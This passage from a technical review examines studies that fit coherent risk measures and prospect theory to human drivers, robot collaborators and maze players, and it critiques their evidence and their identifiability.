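Chen and colleagues published one participant's envelope. They called this participant risk-seeking because the envelope gave the leader's deceleration a low probability. Its main boundary came from stage 25, where the participant kept up a high speed even though the cars had been closing rapidly for about 4 seconds. The researchers inferred that the participant thought the leader was unlikely to decelerate, since otherwise the participant would have slowed down earlier to avoid a collision.

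Alternatively, the participant may not have been paying attention, or may have misjudged the simulated car's brakes. The cutting method cannot distinguish between these explanations. In this case, a few seconds of driving determined most of what the researchers concluded about the participant.

Chen and colleagues then calculated what the adaptive rule would have done at stage 25. It would have kept speed with probability 0.38, accelerated with probability 0.42 and decelerated with probability 0.20. They took the higher probability of accelerating as support for their method, and concluded more generally that the rule would have favoured the manoeuvres that led to useful cuts.

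This is weak support, because the paper gives the probabilities only for stage 25, and a rule that ranked three manoeuvres at random would put the right one first a third of the time. The misprint also makes it hard to say how much the rule would have changed the leader's behaviour. If the true probability of acceleration was 0.4, the rule would have raised it by only 0.02. The larger changes would have been more stages at constant speed and fewer decelerations.

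Stage 25 was informative because of how the participant prepared, but the preparation was over before the leader drew its manoeuvre for that stage. The preparation was so revealing because the cars were closing fast. That situation had developed earlier, so the leader's earlier draws may explain why the stage was informative. A better check would be to test whether the rule would have favoured the manoeuvres that led to it.

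### Why there was no second drive

Chen and colleagues analysed a single continuous drive because they thought that most people keep the same assessment of the leader throughout one. They decided against having each participant drive twice, once behind an ordinary leader and once behind an adaptive one, to compare how quickly the envelope settles. Participants tend to change their driving style between sessions, because at first they cannot drive quite as they intend in an unfamiliar simulator, and in the next session they try to "do better".

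If style changes that easily, a difference between two drives could come from practice rather than from the leader. Standard ways to control for this are to have half the participants drive behind the adaptive leader first and half drive behind it second, or to have each person drive only once, behind a randomly assigned leader. Both designs need a reasonable number of participants, which may have been the real difficulty.

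Even with a single drive, Chen and colleagues could have fitted the model to one part and predicted the rest, as Majumdar and colleagues did with their two minutes of test driving. But Chen and colleagues reported no prediction errors on held-out data from people and did not compare the coherent-risk model with a risk-neutral one, so their experiment provides no evidence about which model predicts drivers better.

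### Probing real drivers

*Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) had already tested a simulated autonomous car that probed a nearby human driver to find out whether they were attentive or distracted. The car chose the action it expected to reduce its uncertainty the most, such as nudging into the driver's lane, inching into an intersection or braking slightly in front of the driver. In a user study where some drivers were distracted by their phones, this approach identified the driver's state significantly more accurately than passive observation.

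Sadigh and colleagues had an easier problem because they were choosing between two states and knew the right answer, having set up the distraction themselves. Researchers can't directly observe a participant's true risk envelope, so a similar test of Chen and colleagues' method would have to judge the estimated envelopes by how well they predict later driving.

The 2016 car also balanced what it could learn against the need to avoid collisions. Chen and colleagues' score has no term for avoiding collisions, so a leader that follows it would brake hard in front of a tailgater whenever doing so would produce a new cut, which is harmless in a simulator but dangerous on a road.

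Later work on choosing informative situations has also relied on simulation. In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023), an algorithm set decision problems for an artificial agent to identify the agent's attitude to risk and its costs from 36 candidates. This took up to 5,000 rounds with random problems and far fewer with well-chosen ones. The algorithm could set the probabilities of the outcomes freely, but the paper notes that a learner has much less influence in driving, where cars must obey physical laws. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) reports simulated gains from a car that probes other drivers, and suggests dropping the assumption that those drivers never adapt.

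Chen and colleagues assumed that each participant's envelope stayed fixed, though they had doubts about this. They expected their approach to also work with models in which the envelope can change, as long as what the algorithm has already learned about a person remains valid.

An adaptive leader makes that condition harder to meet, because its choices change what the participant experiences. At the probabilities calculated for stage 25, the leader would decelerate on two draws in ten, compared with the three or four that participants were used to. A participant who noticed would have good reason to follow more closely, and the algorithm would then combine cuts from before and after the change.

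## A traffic light and a robot arm: the 2020 experiments with prospect theory

The car-following experiments compared models by how well they predicted people, but no robot acted on the predictions. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) had a robot arm stack cups with a person and tested whether the two worked together better when the arm had a more accurate model of its partner. In a separate survey, they asked people what they would do at a yellow traffic light.

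Neither study uses a coherent risk measure. Kwon and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford, fitted cumulative prospect theory, a model of choice that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. In this theory, people distort both probabilities and outcomes, and usually weigh losses more heavily than gains.

### How prospect theory changes a gamble

Kwon and colleagues worked with rewards instead of costs. A value function turns each reward $R$ into the value that a person places on it:

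$$v(R) = \begin{cases} R^{\alpha} & \text{if } R \geq 0 \\ -\lambda(-R)^{\beta} & \text{if } R < 0. \end{cases}$$

Zero is the reference point that separates gains from losses. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. When $\lambda$ is above 1, a loss hurts more than a gain of the same size pleases.

A weighting function does the same kind of thing to probabilities. For gains it is

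$$w^{+}(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}},$$

and for losses the formula is the same, with $\delta$ in place of $\gamma$. Exponents somewhat below 1 raise small probabilities and lower large ones. If a gamble has several possible gains, the theory weights the probability of doing at least as well as each one, and an outcome counts for the amount it adds to that total. Losses work the same way, starting from the worst. Kwon and colleagues then rescaled the weights to add up to 1.

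Suppose a driver at a yellow light can either stop and pay a late fee on a rental car, or accelerate and risk a $500 ticket. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the values that Tversky and Kahneman reported: 0.88 for both $\alpha$ and $\beta$, 2.25 for $\lambda$, 0.61 for $\gamma$ and 0.69 for $\delta$. The table uses these values but leaves out the rescaling, which changes the results only slightly.

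| Chance of a red light | Weighted chance | Average cost of accelerating | Highest fee the driver would pay to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | $25 | $41 |
| 95% | 85% | $475 | $416 |

This driver is cautious when the light rarely turns red, and would pay a $35 fee to avoid an average loss of $25. But when the light nearly always turns red, the driver takes risks and would accelerate rather than pay a $450 fee. The value of $\lambda$ makes no difference here because both options are losses.

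Both studies use a "noisily rational" person as the baseline. This person follows the exponential rule from the 2018 driving model, so they are more likely to choose actions with higher expected reward. The prospect-theory model uses the same rule but replaces the expected reward with its distorted version.

With two options, the baseline can never predict that most people will choose the one with the lower expected reward. At most, it can predict an even split, by treating choices as completely random. It also takes the stated payoffs as given, whereas Singh and colleagues refitted six feature weights for their risk-neutral model. That makes the baseline easier to beat than the one in the 2018 driving experiment.

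### The yellow light

Kwon and colleagues recruited 30 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The participants answered questions about the rental car and did not drive, even in a simulator. The chance of a red light was either 5 or 95 per cent. The researchers gave this chance directly in some questions. In others they gave a record of earlier drivers (for example, that the light had turned red for 19 of the 380 cars that accelerated), and in others they said only that the light would turn red with some probability. Each participant answered under an eight-second limit and then again with no limit.

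Most people chose to stop in every condition. In the 2021 workshop version of the paper, Kwon and colleagues gave the shares for the eight conditions in which participants had some information about the probability, and these range from 55 to 80 per cent. Stopping was the better choice when the chance of red was 95 per cent, but accelerating was better when it was 5 per cent. (For both to be true, the late fee has to be between $25 and $475.)

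The researchers scored each model by how far its predicted split between stopping and accelerating was from the actual one, using the logarithm of the Kullback-Leibler divergence (lower is better). The prospect-theory model averaged −5.7 and the baseline −3.3. The whole difference came from the conditions with a 5 per cent chance of red. At 95 per cent, where most people made the better choice, the two models did about equally well.

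In the fitted prospect-theory model, people stop at 5 per cent because they overestimate both the chance of a red light and the cost of running it. Many people might also refuse to speed through a yellow light out of habit or fear of a crash, neither of which is in the payoffs. The model can represent these motives only as distorted fines and probabilities.

Kwon and colleagues also asked about situations where one option had a much higher expected reward, and participants chose it 93 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that modelling risk matters most when the expected rewards are close. This makes sense, because a modest distortion can reverse only a close decision.

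They then simulated drivers, keeping the chance of a red light at 95 per cent and varying how many drivers accelerated. When most accelerated, only the prospect-theory model could match them. The researchers took this as evidence that the model's advantage depends on people making the worse choice, whether timid or reckless. The result also shows that the model is flexible enough to fit a majority in either direction.

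That flexibility makes the accuracy scores less impressive than they look, because the researchers scored each model on the same answers they had used to fit it. In any one condition, those answers amount to a single number, the share of people who stopped, and the prospect-theory model has up to six adjustable parameters to match it.

The reported significance tests don't solve this problem. They appear to treat 30 random draws of each model's parameters per condition as the sample, rather than the 30 people. The overall comparison has 239 degrees of freedom, which matches eight conditions with 30 draws each. Taking more draws would make such a test more significant without adding any data from people.

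### Two towers

In the cup-stacking task, a person and a one-armed Fetch robot build a tower from five cups. The robot knows where the cups are but not which ones its partner will pick up. A stable tower takes more work, never falls and earns 20 points. An unstable one is quicker to build and earns 105 points if it stands, but it falls 80 per cent of the time. A fallen tower earned nothing, according to the Stanford AI Lab's account of the study.

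The unstable tower is therefore worth 21 points on average, only one more than the stable tower, so the baseline favours the unstable tower.

Kwon and colleagues first asked 50 people online, 14 affiliated with Stanford and 36 from Mechanical Turk, to choose between a stable and an unstable tower. Participants saw the payoffs and watched five videos of each tower being built. The stable tower stood in all five of its videos, and the unstable one fell in four of its five. Eighty-four per cent of participants chose the stable tower. The prospect-theory model had a log divergence of −8.7, compared with −1.3 for the baseline, where a lower value means a closer fit.

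The baseline did no better than predicting an even split, which would score about −1.4. A score of −8.7 means that the prospect-theory model's prediction was typically within about one percentage point of the real share. But once again the model was matching a single number that was already in its training data.

With Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values and a reference point of zero, prospect theory predicts that people will gamble on the unstable tower. The weighting function raises the 20 per cent chance of success to 26 per cent, so the unstable tower is worth 15.7, compared with 14.0 for the stable one. To match the real choices, the fitted parameters had to differ from Tversky and Kahneman's, for instance through a more sharply curved value function.

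A coherent risk measure can explain the preference for the stable tower with almost no risk aversion. If the risk envelope allows the probability of collapse to be 81 per cent instead of 80, the unstable tower's worst-case average drops to 19.95 points, just below the 20 for the stable one. The stable tower's popularity is therefore no reason to prefer either family of models.

### Working with the arm

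In the laboratory study, ten members of the Stanford community built towers with the real robot. Six of them had worked with it before. Each did ten practice builds in a random order, half with the robot using the baseline and half with it using prospect theory. They then did one recorded build with each version, and the researchers balanced which came first.

Participants built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. The baseline robot predicted they would build the unstable one and often reached for a cup its partner wanted, so it had to back off and plan again. The prospect-theory robot predicted the stable tower and reached for a cup that would help build it.

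| Measure | Result favouring the prospect-theory robot | Reported significance |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the tower | $t(9) = 2.89$ | $p < 0.05$ |
| Distance the robot's hand travelled | $t(9) = 2.24$ | $p < 0.05$ |
| Rated as more efficient | $t(9) = 3.01$ | $p < 0.05$ |
| Preferred as a partner | $t(9) = 2.09$ | $p < 0.07$ |

Kwon and colleagues plotted the times and distances but did not state them as numbers. The test result for time implies that the average saving was about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the savings across the ten people. That is a large effect, though very uncertain with so few participants. The result for distance is weaker. With ten people, a two-sided test needs a $t$ of 2.26 to reach the usual threshold, so 2.24 passes only if one tests solely for an improvement. (The researchers had predicted one.)

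They called the shorter distance a gain in safety, reasoning that a robot travels further when it gets in its partner's way and has to replan. But distance measures interference rather than collisions, and a robot could take a long detour without endangering anyone.

Participants also rated how much they enjoyed the interaction, how well the robot understood them, how well it predicted which cups they would stack, and which robot anticipated them better. All four ratings favoured the prospect-theory robot, but not significantly. People noticed that the work went faster but did not clearly notice better prediction, though one complained that the baseline robot "tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab".

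These results are good evidence that a robot works better when it plans for the tower its partner is likely to build. They provide much less support for prospect theory, because any model that predicted the stable tower would have sent the arm to the same cups. The 84 per cent figure from the online survey would have been enough to make that prediction. A stronger comparison would include a third robot that assumes its partner will do what most people did before.

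### Mazes

The paper's appendix describes the only test on behaviour that the researchers had not used to fit their models. Seventeen people each played two maze games in which they collected points on the way to a goal. Each maze had two versions with the same walls but different points. Players could see both sets of points and knew they had a 95 per cent chance of being in one version and a 5 per cent chance of being in the other. They had two minutes per game, too little time for most people to calculate the best route.

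The researchers fitted both models to each person's route through one maze, then compared the probabilities the models assigned to that person's route through the other maze. The prospect-theory model did better on average, by a statistically significant margin. This is stronger evidence than its near-perfect scores in the survey and the cup task, because its extra parameters could have made its predictions for the other maze worse.

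Twelve of the 17 players took a 5 per cent chance of 25 points over a certain 2, although the gamble was worth only 1.25 on average. Fifteen chose a safe road that gave 0.9 points, with a 5 per cent chance of 0.1 more, over a risky one that gave 1.6 points with a 5 per cent chance of losing 10. The risky road was worth 1.1 on average and the safe one about 0.9. At least ten players must have taken the first gamble and refused the second.

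Taken on their own, both choices make sense for someone who treats a 5 per cent chance as if it were 10 per cent. The gamble is then worth 2.5 points instead of 1.25, and the value of the risky road drops to 0.6. Prospect theory predicts such overweighting of rare events, and with Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values it weights a 5 per cent chance of a gain as 13 per cent.

### How the two families differ

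A coherent risk measure evaluates each option under the worst distribution in a set. If the set includes the true probabilities, an option can never seem better than its true average. A person who follows such a measure never gambles to avoid a guaranteed cost that is lower than the gamble's average cost. The driver in the first table does gamble this way, preferring to accelerate at a 95 per cent chance of red rather than pay $450.

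The difference is less clear in practice because a fitted envelope does not have to contain the true probabilities, and participant 2's envelope in the 2018 driving experiment did not. An envelope entirely above 5 per cent could explain both maze choices.

Prospect theory also depends on a reference point, and moving it can reverse a choice. Kwon and colleagues set it at zero, but *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* explains that the general theory allows other values. Suppose a cup stacker thinks of the 20 points for the stable tower as already theirs. The unstable tower then offers a gain of 85 or a loss of 20. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, its total value is negative, so this person builds the stable tower, whereas the same parameters favoured the unstable one when the reference point was zero. Under a coherent risk measure,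 subtracting 20 points from every outcome cannot change which option is better.

Loss aversion matters only in gambles that mix gains and losses. With the reference point at zero, the cup task has no losses and the traffic-light task has no gains, so neither task can measure how loss-averse people are.

A weighting function applies to any probability, so a researcher who has fitted it at 5 per cent can use it to make a prediction at 20 per cent. Researchers who have fitted an envelope for one leader in the driving game cannot tell how it should change for a leader that brakes less often unless they assume a formula such as conditional value-at-risk. A weighting function, however, needs a known probability, and Kwon and colleagues acknowledged that their robot must know the rewards and probabilities its partner faces. The driving experiments withheld the probabilities, and an envelope can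 represent that ignorance directly.

### When the robot has the wrong model

A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) tests what happens when a robot misjudges its human partner's attitude to risk. The researchers conditioned people to be either risk-averse or risk-seeking, then paired them with a robot that had a correct or incorrect model of their attitude. In both simulated and human trials, an incorrect model significantly reduced the team's reward and the number of tasks it completed. People also trusted the robot less, and their trust fell over time. Unlike in the driving experiments, the researchers knew which model was correct because they had set the attitudes themselves. But the robot did not have to infer anyone's attitude from their behaviour.

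In July 2026, Tung and colleagues studied a different problem, in which a robot that ignores attitudes to risk learns the wrong goals. Their robot moves among pedestrians and learns what simulated users want from their choices between pairs of actions.

For each scene, the researchers considered seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left, and simulated each one 50 times with randomly behaving pedestrians. They summarised every run with five features, including the number of collisions and the progress towards the goal. The simulated user then chose between two actions by the exponential rule, based on how the user valued each action's possible outcomes. Risk-neutral users averaged over the 50 runs. Others followed prospect theory, either with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters or with a stronger version in which losses count three times as much as gains. If one run in 50 ends in a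 collision and the user sees it as the worst loss, the user gives that 2 per cent chance a weight of about 8 per cent with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters and 14 per cent in the stronger version.

Tung and colleagues compared a learning algorithm that assumed a risk-neutral user with one that estimated the prospect-theory parameters along with the feature weights. They measured regret, the value lost when the learned model chooses the action in a new scene instead of the user. They reported regret as curves averaged over five runs and gave no numerical values in the text.

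With risk-neutral users, the risk-neutral algorithm had lower regret because the prospect-theory algorithm had extra parameters to learn for no benefit. With prospect-theory users, the prospect-theory algorithm's regret fell steadily with more observed choices, while the risk-neutral algorithm's regret stayed higher. Tung and colleagues suggested that the risk-neutral algorithm may account for cautious choices by distorting its estimate of what the user wants. An observer makes the same mistake in the example of following close or far, by taking caution about braking for a stronger dislike of being close.

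The outcome was likely from the start because each algorithm did best with simulated users built to match its own assumptions. The study illustrates what a robot could lose by assuming that a cautious person is risk neutral. It cannot show whether real people resemble the simulated ones, and Tung and colleagues left tests with people for future work.

### People at the controls

Apart from the car-following experiments, no study published by late 2026 appears to have fitted a coherent risk measure to the actions of people operating a robot, drone or vehicle. The closest is a remote-driving study by Meng, Wang and colleagues, published in *PATH* in October 2026. Fifteen people each made 15 trips with a small ground vehicle over a hillside near Beijing, watching through its camera. Inverse reinforcement learning then produced five candidate maps of how undesirable each patch of ground is to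 cross.

To recommend a route, the system combines the five maps in a way that resembles conditional value-at-risk. For a cautious operator, it uses the highest of the five costs for each patch, and for an aggressive operator, it averages all five. The system takes the operator's level of caution from a five-item questionnaire rather than estimating it from their driving.

Meng and colleagues tested the system on people it had not learned from. For one aggressive operator, the recommended path was on average 0.17 metres from the real one with the aggressive setting and 0.61 metres with the cautious setting. For one cautious operator, the distances were 0.15 metres with the cautious setting and 0.58 metres with the aggressive one. The matched setting was closer for both operators, but two people are too few to show that the questionnaire works in general.

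*Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments* (Suresh, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) gives some reason to doubt that it would. Its 82 participants chose routes through an imaginary supermarket with coughing customers and answered a standard questionnaire about risk-taking. Their answers had essentially no relationship with the routes they chose.

Other researchers have fitted risk-sensitive models to physical control, but without using coherent risk measures. In *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty* (Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert, 2010), people steered a randomly moving virtual ball towards a target. The paper's model adds the variance of the cost to its average for a cautious person and subtracts it for a risk-seeking one. Combining average and variance this way violates the monotonicity condition for coherent measures.

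*Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fitted prospect theory to the behaviour of ten people who held the handle of a robot. On each trial, the robot either helped them reach a target or pushed them sideways. A screen showed the probability of a push, which ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, and participants could brace in advance or relax. Five people almost always braced, while the other five braced more often as a push became more likely.

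Lin and colleagues described the people who always braced as strongly risk-averse, but the fitted model attributes their choices mostly to a very low penalty on effort. A risk-neutral person who barely minded the effort would also brace every time. An ordinary logistic regression, which has no psychological content, fitted the choices about as well as prospect theory did. The fitted probability distortions also changed considerably with the starting values of the search, so Lin and colleagues did not claim that the theory applies to this kind of task.

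Suresh and colleagues compared the two families directly, but their participants only chose routes in a survey. On a scale from 0 to 1, the routes people chose differed from the predicted ones by an average of 0.4 under expected risk, 0.3 under conditional value-at-risk and 0.2 under prospect theory. The scoring method guaranteed this order. For each person, conditional value-at-risk was scored on the better of a risk-neutral and a risk-averse prediction. Prospect theory was scored on the best of those two and a third prediction, which the researchers called risk-insensitive, so it could never score worse. On their own, the risk-averse and risk-insensitive predictions were both off by 0.3.

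## Whether the fitted model measures attitude to risk

Singh and colleagues called participant 2 risk-averse based on an envelope fitted to one minute of driving. People usually think of an attitude to risk as something that carries over from one situation to the next. The researchers wanted to estimate the envelope separately from the cost function partly so they could make predictions in new settings, where a person's costs might change but the risk measure would not. This works only if the envelope reflects the person's attitude to risk. It could also reflect what the person believed about the leader, or something about driving that the cost function leaves out.

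### Caution or a mistaken belief

Suppose two drivers in the 2018 simulator both keep a long gap behind the leader. One knows that the leader decelerates on 30 per cent of draws, but dreads a collision. The other has no special fear of collisions, but thinks the leader decelerates on 70 per cent of draws. The experimenters never told participants the probabilities, so the ten participants could have included both kinds of driver.

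Comparing the fitted model with a risk-neutral one cannot distinguish a cautious person from one who misjudges the probabilities. The risk-neutral model will predict both people badly, because it leaves out caution and assumes that people use the true probabilities. A model with a flexible envelope can improve on it in both cases.

Experience should have corrected some mistaken beliefs. The minute used for fitting had about 40 draws, so participants could expect to see about 12 decelerations. Someone estimating the probability of deceleration by counting would have needed to see 20 to arrive at 0.5, the lower end of participant 2's range, and the chance of seeing at least 20 is under 1 per cent. Everyone faced the same sequence of manoeuvres, so luck also cannot explain why the envelopes of participants 2 and 5 lean in opposite directions.

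But people who are busy steering probably do not count how often the leader brakes. The experimenters had introduced the leader as an "erratic driver", which might lead some people to expect a lot of braking, and a near miss is easier to remember than a leader pulling away. Neither driving paper reports asking participants how often they thought the leader braked, which would have taken a few seconds at the end of the session.

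### The missing baseline

A better rival to the coherent-risk model would be a driver who minimises expected cost under a personal set of probabilities. For each participant, the researchers would fit one distribution $\hat{p}$ along with the feature weights, and the cost of an action $u$ would be

$$\tau(u) = \sum_j \hat{p}_j \, C(u, j).$$

This is the coherent-risk model with the envelope shrunk to a single point, which can lie anywhere in the simplex instead of only at the true probabilities. With four manoeuvres, it takes three numbers to describe, instead of the eight offsets of the 2018 envelope. None of the driving studies included this model.

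If the fitted-belief model predicted held-out driving as well as the coherent-risk model did, the improvement over the risk-neutral model would come from where the envelope lies, and treating it as a set would add nothing. For participant 2, whose range for deceleration lies entirely above the true value, the fitted-belief model would probably retain a good part of the 22 per cent improvement. If the coherent-risk model still predicted better, that would be evidence that drivers guard against a range of possibilities. Singh and colleagues published their data and code, so anyone could run this comparison without recruiting new drivers.

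Even if the fitted-belief model did well, the fitted distribution might not match what the driver believes. In prospect theory, a person can know that a chance is 5 per cent and act as though it were 10. The distribution would show how heavily the driver weighs each manoeuvre, but only asking the driver directly could show how likely they think each one is.

### Telling the two drivers apart

The earlier example of choosing a gap $u$ shows what kind of data would help. The gap costs $(u-5)^2$ if the leader keeps its speed and $(u-15)^2$ if it brakes. A driver who firmly believes that braking has probability 0.7 minimises

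$$0.3(u-5)^2 + 0.7(u-15)^2,$$

which gives a gap of 12. A driver with an envelope from 0.7 to 0.9 also chooses 12, because at that gap the leader keeping its speed is the more costly outcome and the worst case is the one with the least braking.

Now suppose that braking also causes a fixed damage of 100, whatever the gap.

| Driver | Gap without the damage | Gap with the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Firm belief of 0.7 | 12 | 12 |
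| Envelope from 0.7 to 0.9 | 12 | 14 |

The damage adds 70 to the expected cost of every gap for the driver with the firm belief, so that driver's best gap is still 12. For the driver with the envelope, braking now has the higher cost at any gap below 15, so the worst case becomes a braking probability of 0.9. At that probability, the expected cost is 103 for a gap of 12 and 99 for a gap of 14, so this driver drops back.

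Raising the damage gradually would make the difference even clearer. The driver with the envelope stays at 12 until the damage reaches 40, drops back steadily to 14 as the damage rises to 80, and then stays there, while the driver with the firm belief keeps the same distance throughout.

The coherent-risk model predicts that cautious drivers will drop back because of extra damage, even though dropping back does nothing to prevent that damage. This prediction is unusual, which makes it a good test of the model. If cautious drivers ignored the extra damage, that would count against the model even if it had predicted their ordinary driving well.

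The two drivers can be told apart when the worst outcome changes. In the 2018 simulator it must have changed to some extent without intervention, since the leader's braking tends to be the worst outcome at short range and its acceleration the worst at long range. But each participant mostly drove at a distance they chose, and participant 2 spent most of the drive five or six car lengths back. Singh and colleagues did not report how often the worst outcome changed, so it is hard to say how well their data could have distinguished a range of probabilities from a single one. An experimenter could change the worst outcome deliberately, for instance by deducting points whenever the leader brakes.

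### Envelopes that leave out the true probabilities

A risk-averse person treats an uncertain cost as at least as bad as its average. A coherent risk measure does this for every possible cost only if its envelope contains the true probabilities $p$. The proof takes two lines:

- If $p$ is in $\mathcal{P}$, then $\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_q[Z] \geq \mathbb{E}_p[Z]$ for every cost $Z$, because $p$ is one of the candidates.
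- If $p$ is not in $\mathcal{P}$, a flat boundary separates it from the closed, convex set $\mathcal{P}$, so there is a cost $Z$ with $\mathbb{E}_q[Z] < \mathbb{E}_p[Z]$ for every $q$ in $\mathcal{P}$, and therefore $\rho(Z) < \mathbb{E}_p[Z]$.

Participant 2's envelope does not contain the true probabilities, since its range for deceleration starts at about 0.5 and the true probability is 0.3. A ticket that pays €100 if the leader decelerates at the next draw is therefore worth €30 on average. Someone who decided by participant 2's envelope would value the ticket using the lowest probability of winning, about 0.5, and so would pay up to about €50 for it. That is a reckless price for someone Singh and colleagues inferred to be highly risk-averse. Participant 5's envelope also excludes the true probabilities, but it does so by making deceleration far too unlikely.

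Caution about the true odds can explain a longer gap only up to a limit. In the gap example, suppose the true probability that the leader brakes is 0.3. A risk-neutral driver who knows this chooses a gap of 8. A cautious driver whose envelope includes 0.3 may choose a longer gap, but never one above 10, where both outcomes are equally bad. Above 10, the worse outcome is that the leader keeps its speed, and a cautious driver guards against that by moving closer.

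Something similar may have happened with participant 2, who stayed so far back that the leader's braking was rarely a danger. Caution about the true probabilities would not easily explain such a long gap, so the fitting procedure may have moved the envelope away from those probabilities. Either a mistaken belief about the leader or a preference for long gaps would have this effect.

The joystick experiment raises the same doubt about participant 1. According to Majumdar and colleagues, this participant's fitted region lay almost entirely where slow-downs are very likely. Under the method's assumptions, the region contains the driver's true envelope, so if the true probabilities were outside the region, they were also outside the envelope. In that case, caution about the true probabilities could not fully explain this participant's driving.

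Leaving out the true probabilities is also the only way for a coherent risk measure to produce a "risk-seeking" driver, such as the one Chen and colleagues identified in 2019. Even then, the driver cannot be risk-seeking about everything. Subadditivity implies that $\rho(Z) + \rho(-Z) \geq 0$, so anyone who undervalues the risk of one bet must overvalue the risk of the opposite bet. Someone who enjoys gambling would accept poor odds on either side, so a person who bets on one side and refuses the other seems more like someone with a strong opinion about which side will win.

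Researchers can decide in advance to rule out envelopes that exclude the true probabilities. Cheng and colleagues used only weighted averages of conditional value-at-risk at different levels. Every measure of this kind has an envelope that contains the true probabilities, so it can represent caution but not a mistaken belief. A person who holds a mistaken belief, however, will then look more or less cautious than they are.

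### Covering risk and ambiguity together

Majumdar and colleagues and Singh and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. Both groups accepted that the task could count as a test of risk or of ambiguity, and they considered it an advantage of coherent risk measures that they can represent both with one risk envelope.

This is a good reply if the aim is to predict driving. A car waiting to merge in front of participant 2 has to predict that participant 2 will brake, and the reason hardly matters. The reply is a weaker defence of the labels "risk-averse" and "ambiguity-averse". How someone acts under ambiguity depends on which probabilities they consider possible and on how strongly they guard against the worst of them, and an envelope combines the two.

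The reason for a driver's caution matters once a robot can change what people know. A display of how often the leader has braked should bring participant 2 closer if they keep their distance because of a mistaken belief, but it should make little difference if they know the odds and dread a collision anyway. Telling half the participants the true probabilities before they drive would test this directly. For that half, false beliefs and ambiguity should largely disappear, and any remaining caution would be better evidence of an attitude to risk.

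### Weights and envelope from the same drive

The feature weights are uncertain too, as the values that Singh and colleagues published for participants 2 and 5 show.

| What the feature penalises | Participant 2, coherent-risk | Participant 2, risk-neutral | Participant 5, coherent-risk | Participant 5, risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being too close | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Being too far away | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
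| Travelling at a different speed | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Jerk | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The two models imply very different preferences for participant 5, although both were fitted to the same minute of driving. The weight on being too close is about 0.8 times the weight on being too far away in the risk-neutral model, but only about 0.1 times in the coherent-risk model.

Even for participant 2, whose other weights are nearly the same in both models, the weight on being too close is twice as large in the coherent-risk model. The penalty for being too close does not apply at participant 2's usual distance, so the driving can have contained very little information about that weight.

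For single decisions, Singh and colleagues studied how to recover separate weights and probabilities from the method that estimates their products. Suppose two manoeuvres have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and two features have weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The products are then 0.12 and 0.18 for the first manoeuvre and 0.28 and 0.42 for the second. Adding the products for one manoeuvre gives its probability (0.12 + 0.18 = 0.3), and adding the products for one feature gives its weight (0.12 + 0.28 = 0.4).

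The estimated products may not fit together so neatly, because the linear program does not require it. The researchers suggested two warning signs: widely scattered estimates of the weights, and products that do not split cleanly into a probability and a weight. In a simulation with 200 optimal decisions, the estimated weights clustered near the true ones. The maximum-likelihood fit in the driving experiment, which used about 40 imperfect decisions per person, produces neither of these signs.

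### One environment is not enough

A quantity is identifiable if enough observations would determine it. Cheng and colleagues wrote that the identifiability of coherent risk measures in inverse reinforcement learning "largely remains unresolved". They named one exception, the proof by Singh and colleagues for the cutting method. But that proof guarantees only matching predictions, and two different envelopes can lead to the same predictions.

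Lazzati and Metelli obtained more detailed results for their own model, in which a person with utility function $U$ chooses a plan $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[U\left(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H\right)\right],$$

where $r_1$ to $r_H$ are the rewards collected over $H$ steps. A straight line for $U$ means that the person is risk neutral, a curve that flattens out means risk-averse, and a curve that steepens means risk-seeking. They treated the rewards as known, so that only $U$ remained to be learned. This is an easier problem than the driving experiments faced.

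Even so, choices in one environment don't determine $U$. Suppose someone takes €50 for certain instead of a 50% chance of €150. A square-root utility explains this choice, and so does a utility that rises linearly up to €60 and is almost flat after that. If the prize in the gamble goes up to €300, someone with the square-root utility gambles and someone with the other still takes the €50, so an observer can't predict the second choice from the first.

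Lazzati and Metelli proved that this can happen in planning problems with several steps. Two utilities can explain the same behaviour perfectly but share no optimal plan once the rewards or the probabilities change. A plan that is almost optimal under one can also be far from optimal under the other, so imitating the person is unreliable too.

The positive result is that a person's optimal plans for every possible set of rewards and probabilities uniquely determine their utility. No experiment can observe all of those plans, and the theorem does not give the number of environments that would be enough in practice. It does support varying the environment over recording more behaviour in the same one.

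### Fifteen colleagues and a money game

Lazzati and Metelli also asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in an imaginary money game with four levels and five turns. On each turn, a player can stay at the current level and collect its payment, forgo payment and try to climb, or take double the payment and risk falling. Staying at the starting level pays €30 a turn, while the double payment at the top level is €1,000. Climbing succeeds a third of the time, and taking the double payment leads to a fall a fifth of the time, except at the bottom.

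The researchers asked about 33 combinations of level, turn and money already won. Ten of the 15 people gave answers that depended on how much they had already won. The researchers took this as support for their model, in which past winnings can affect the next choice. The support is modest, because a single careless answer could also make someone appear to take past winnings into account.

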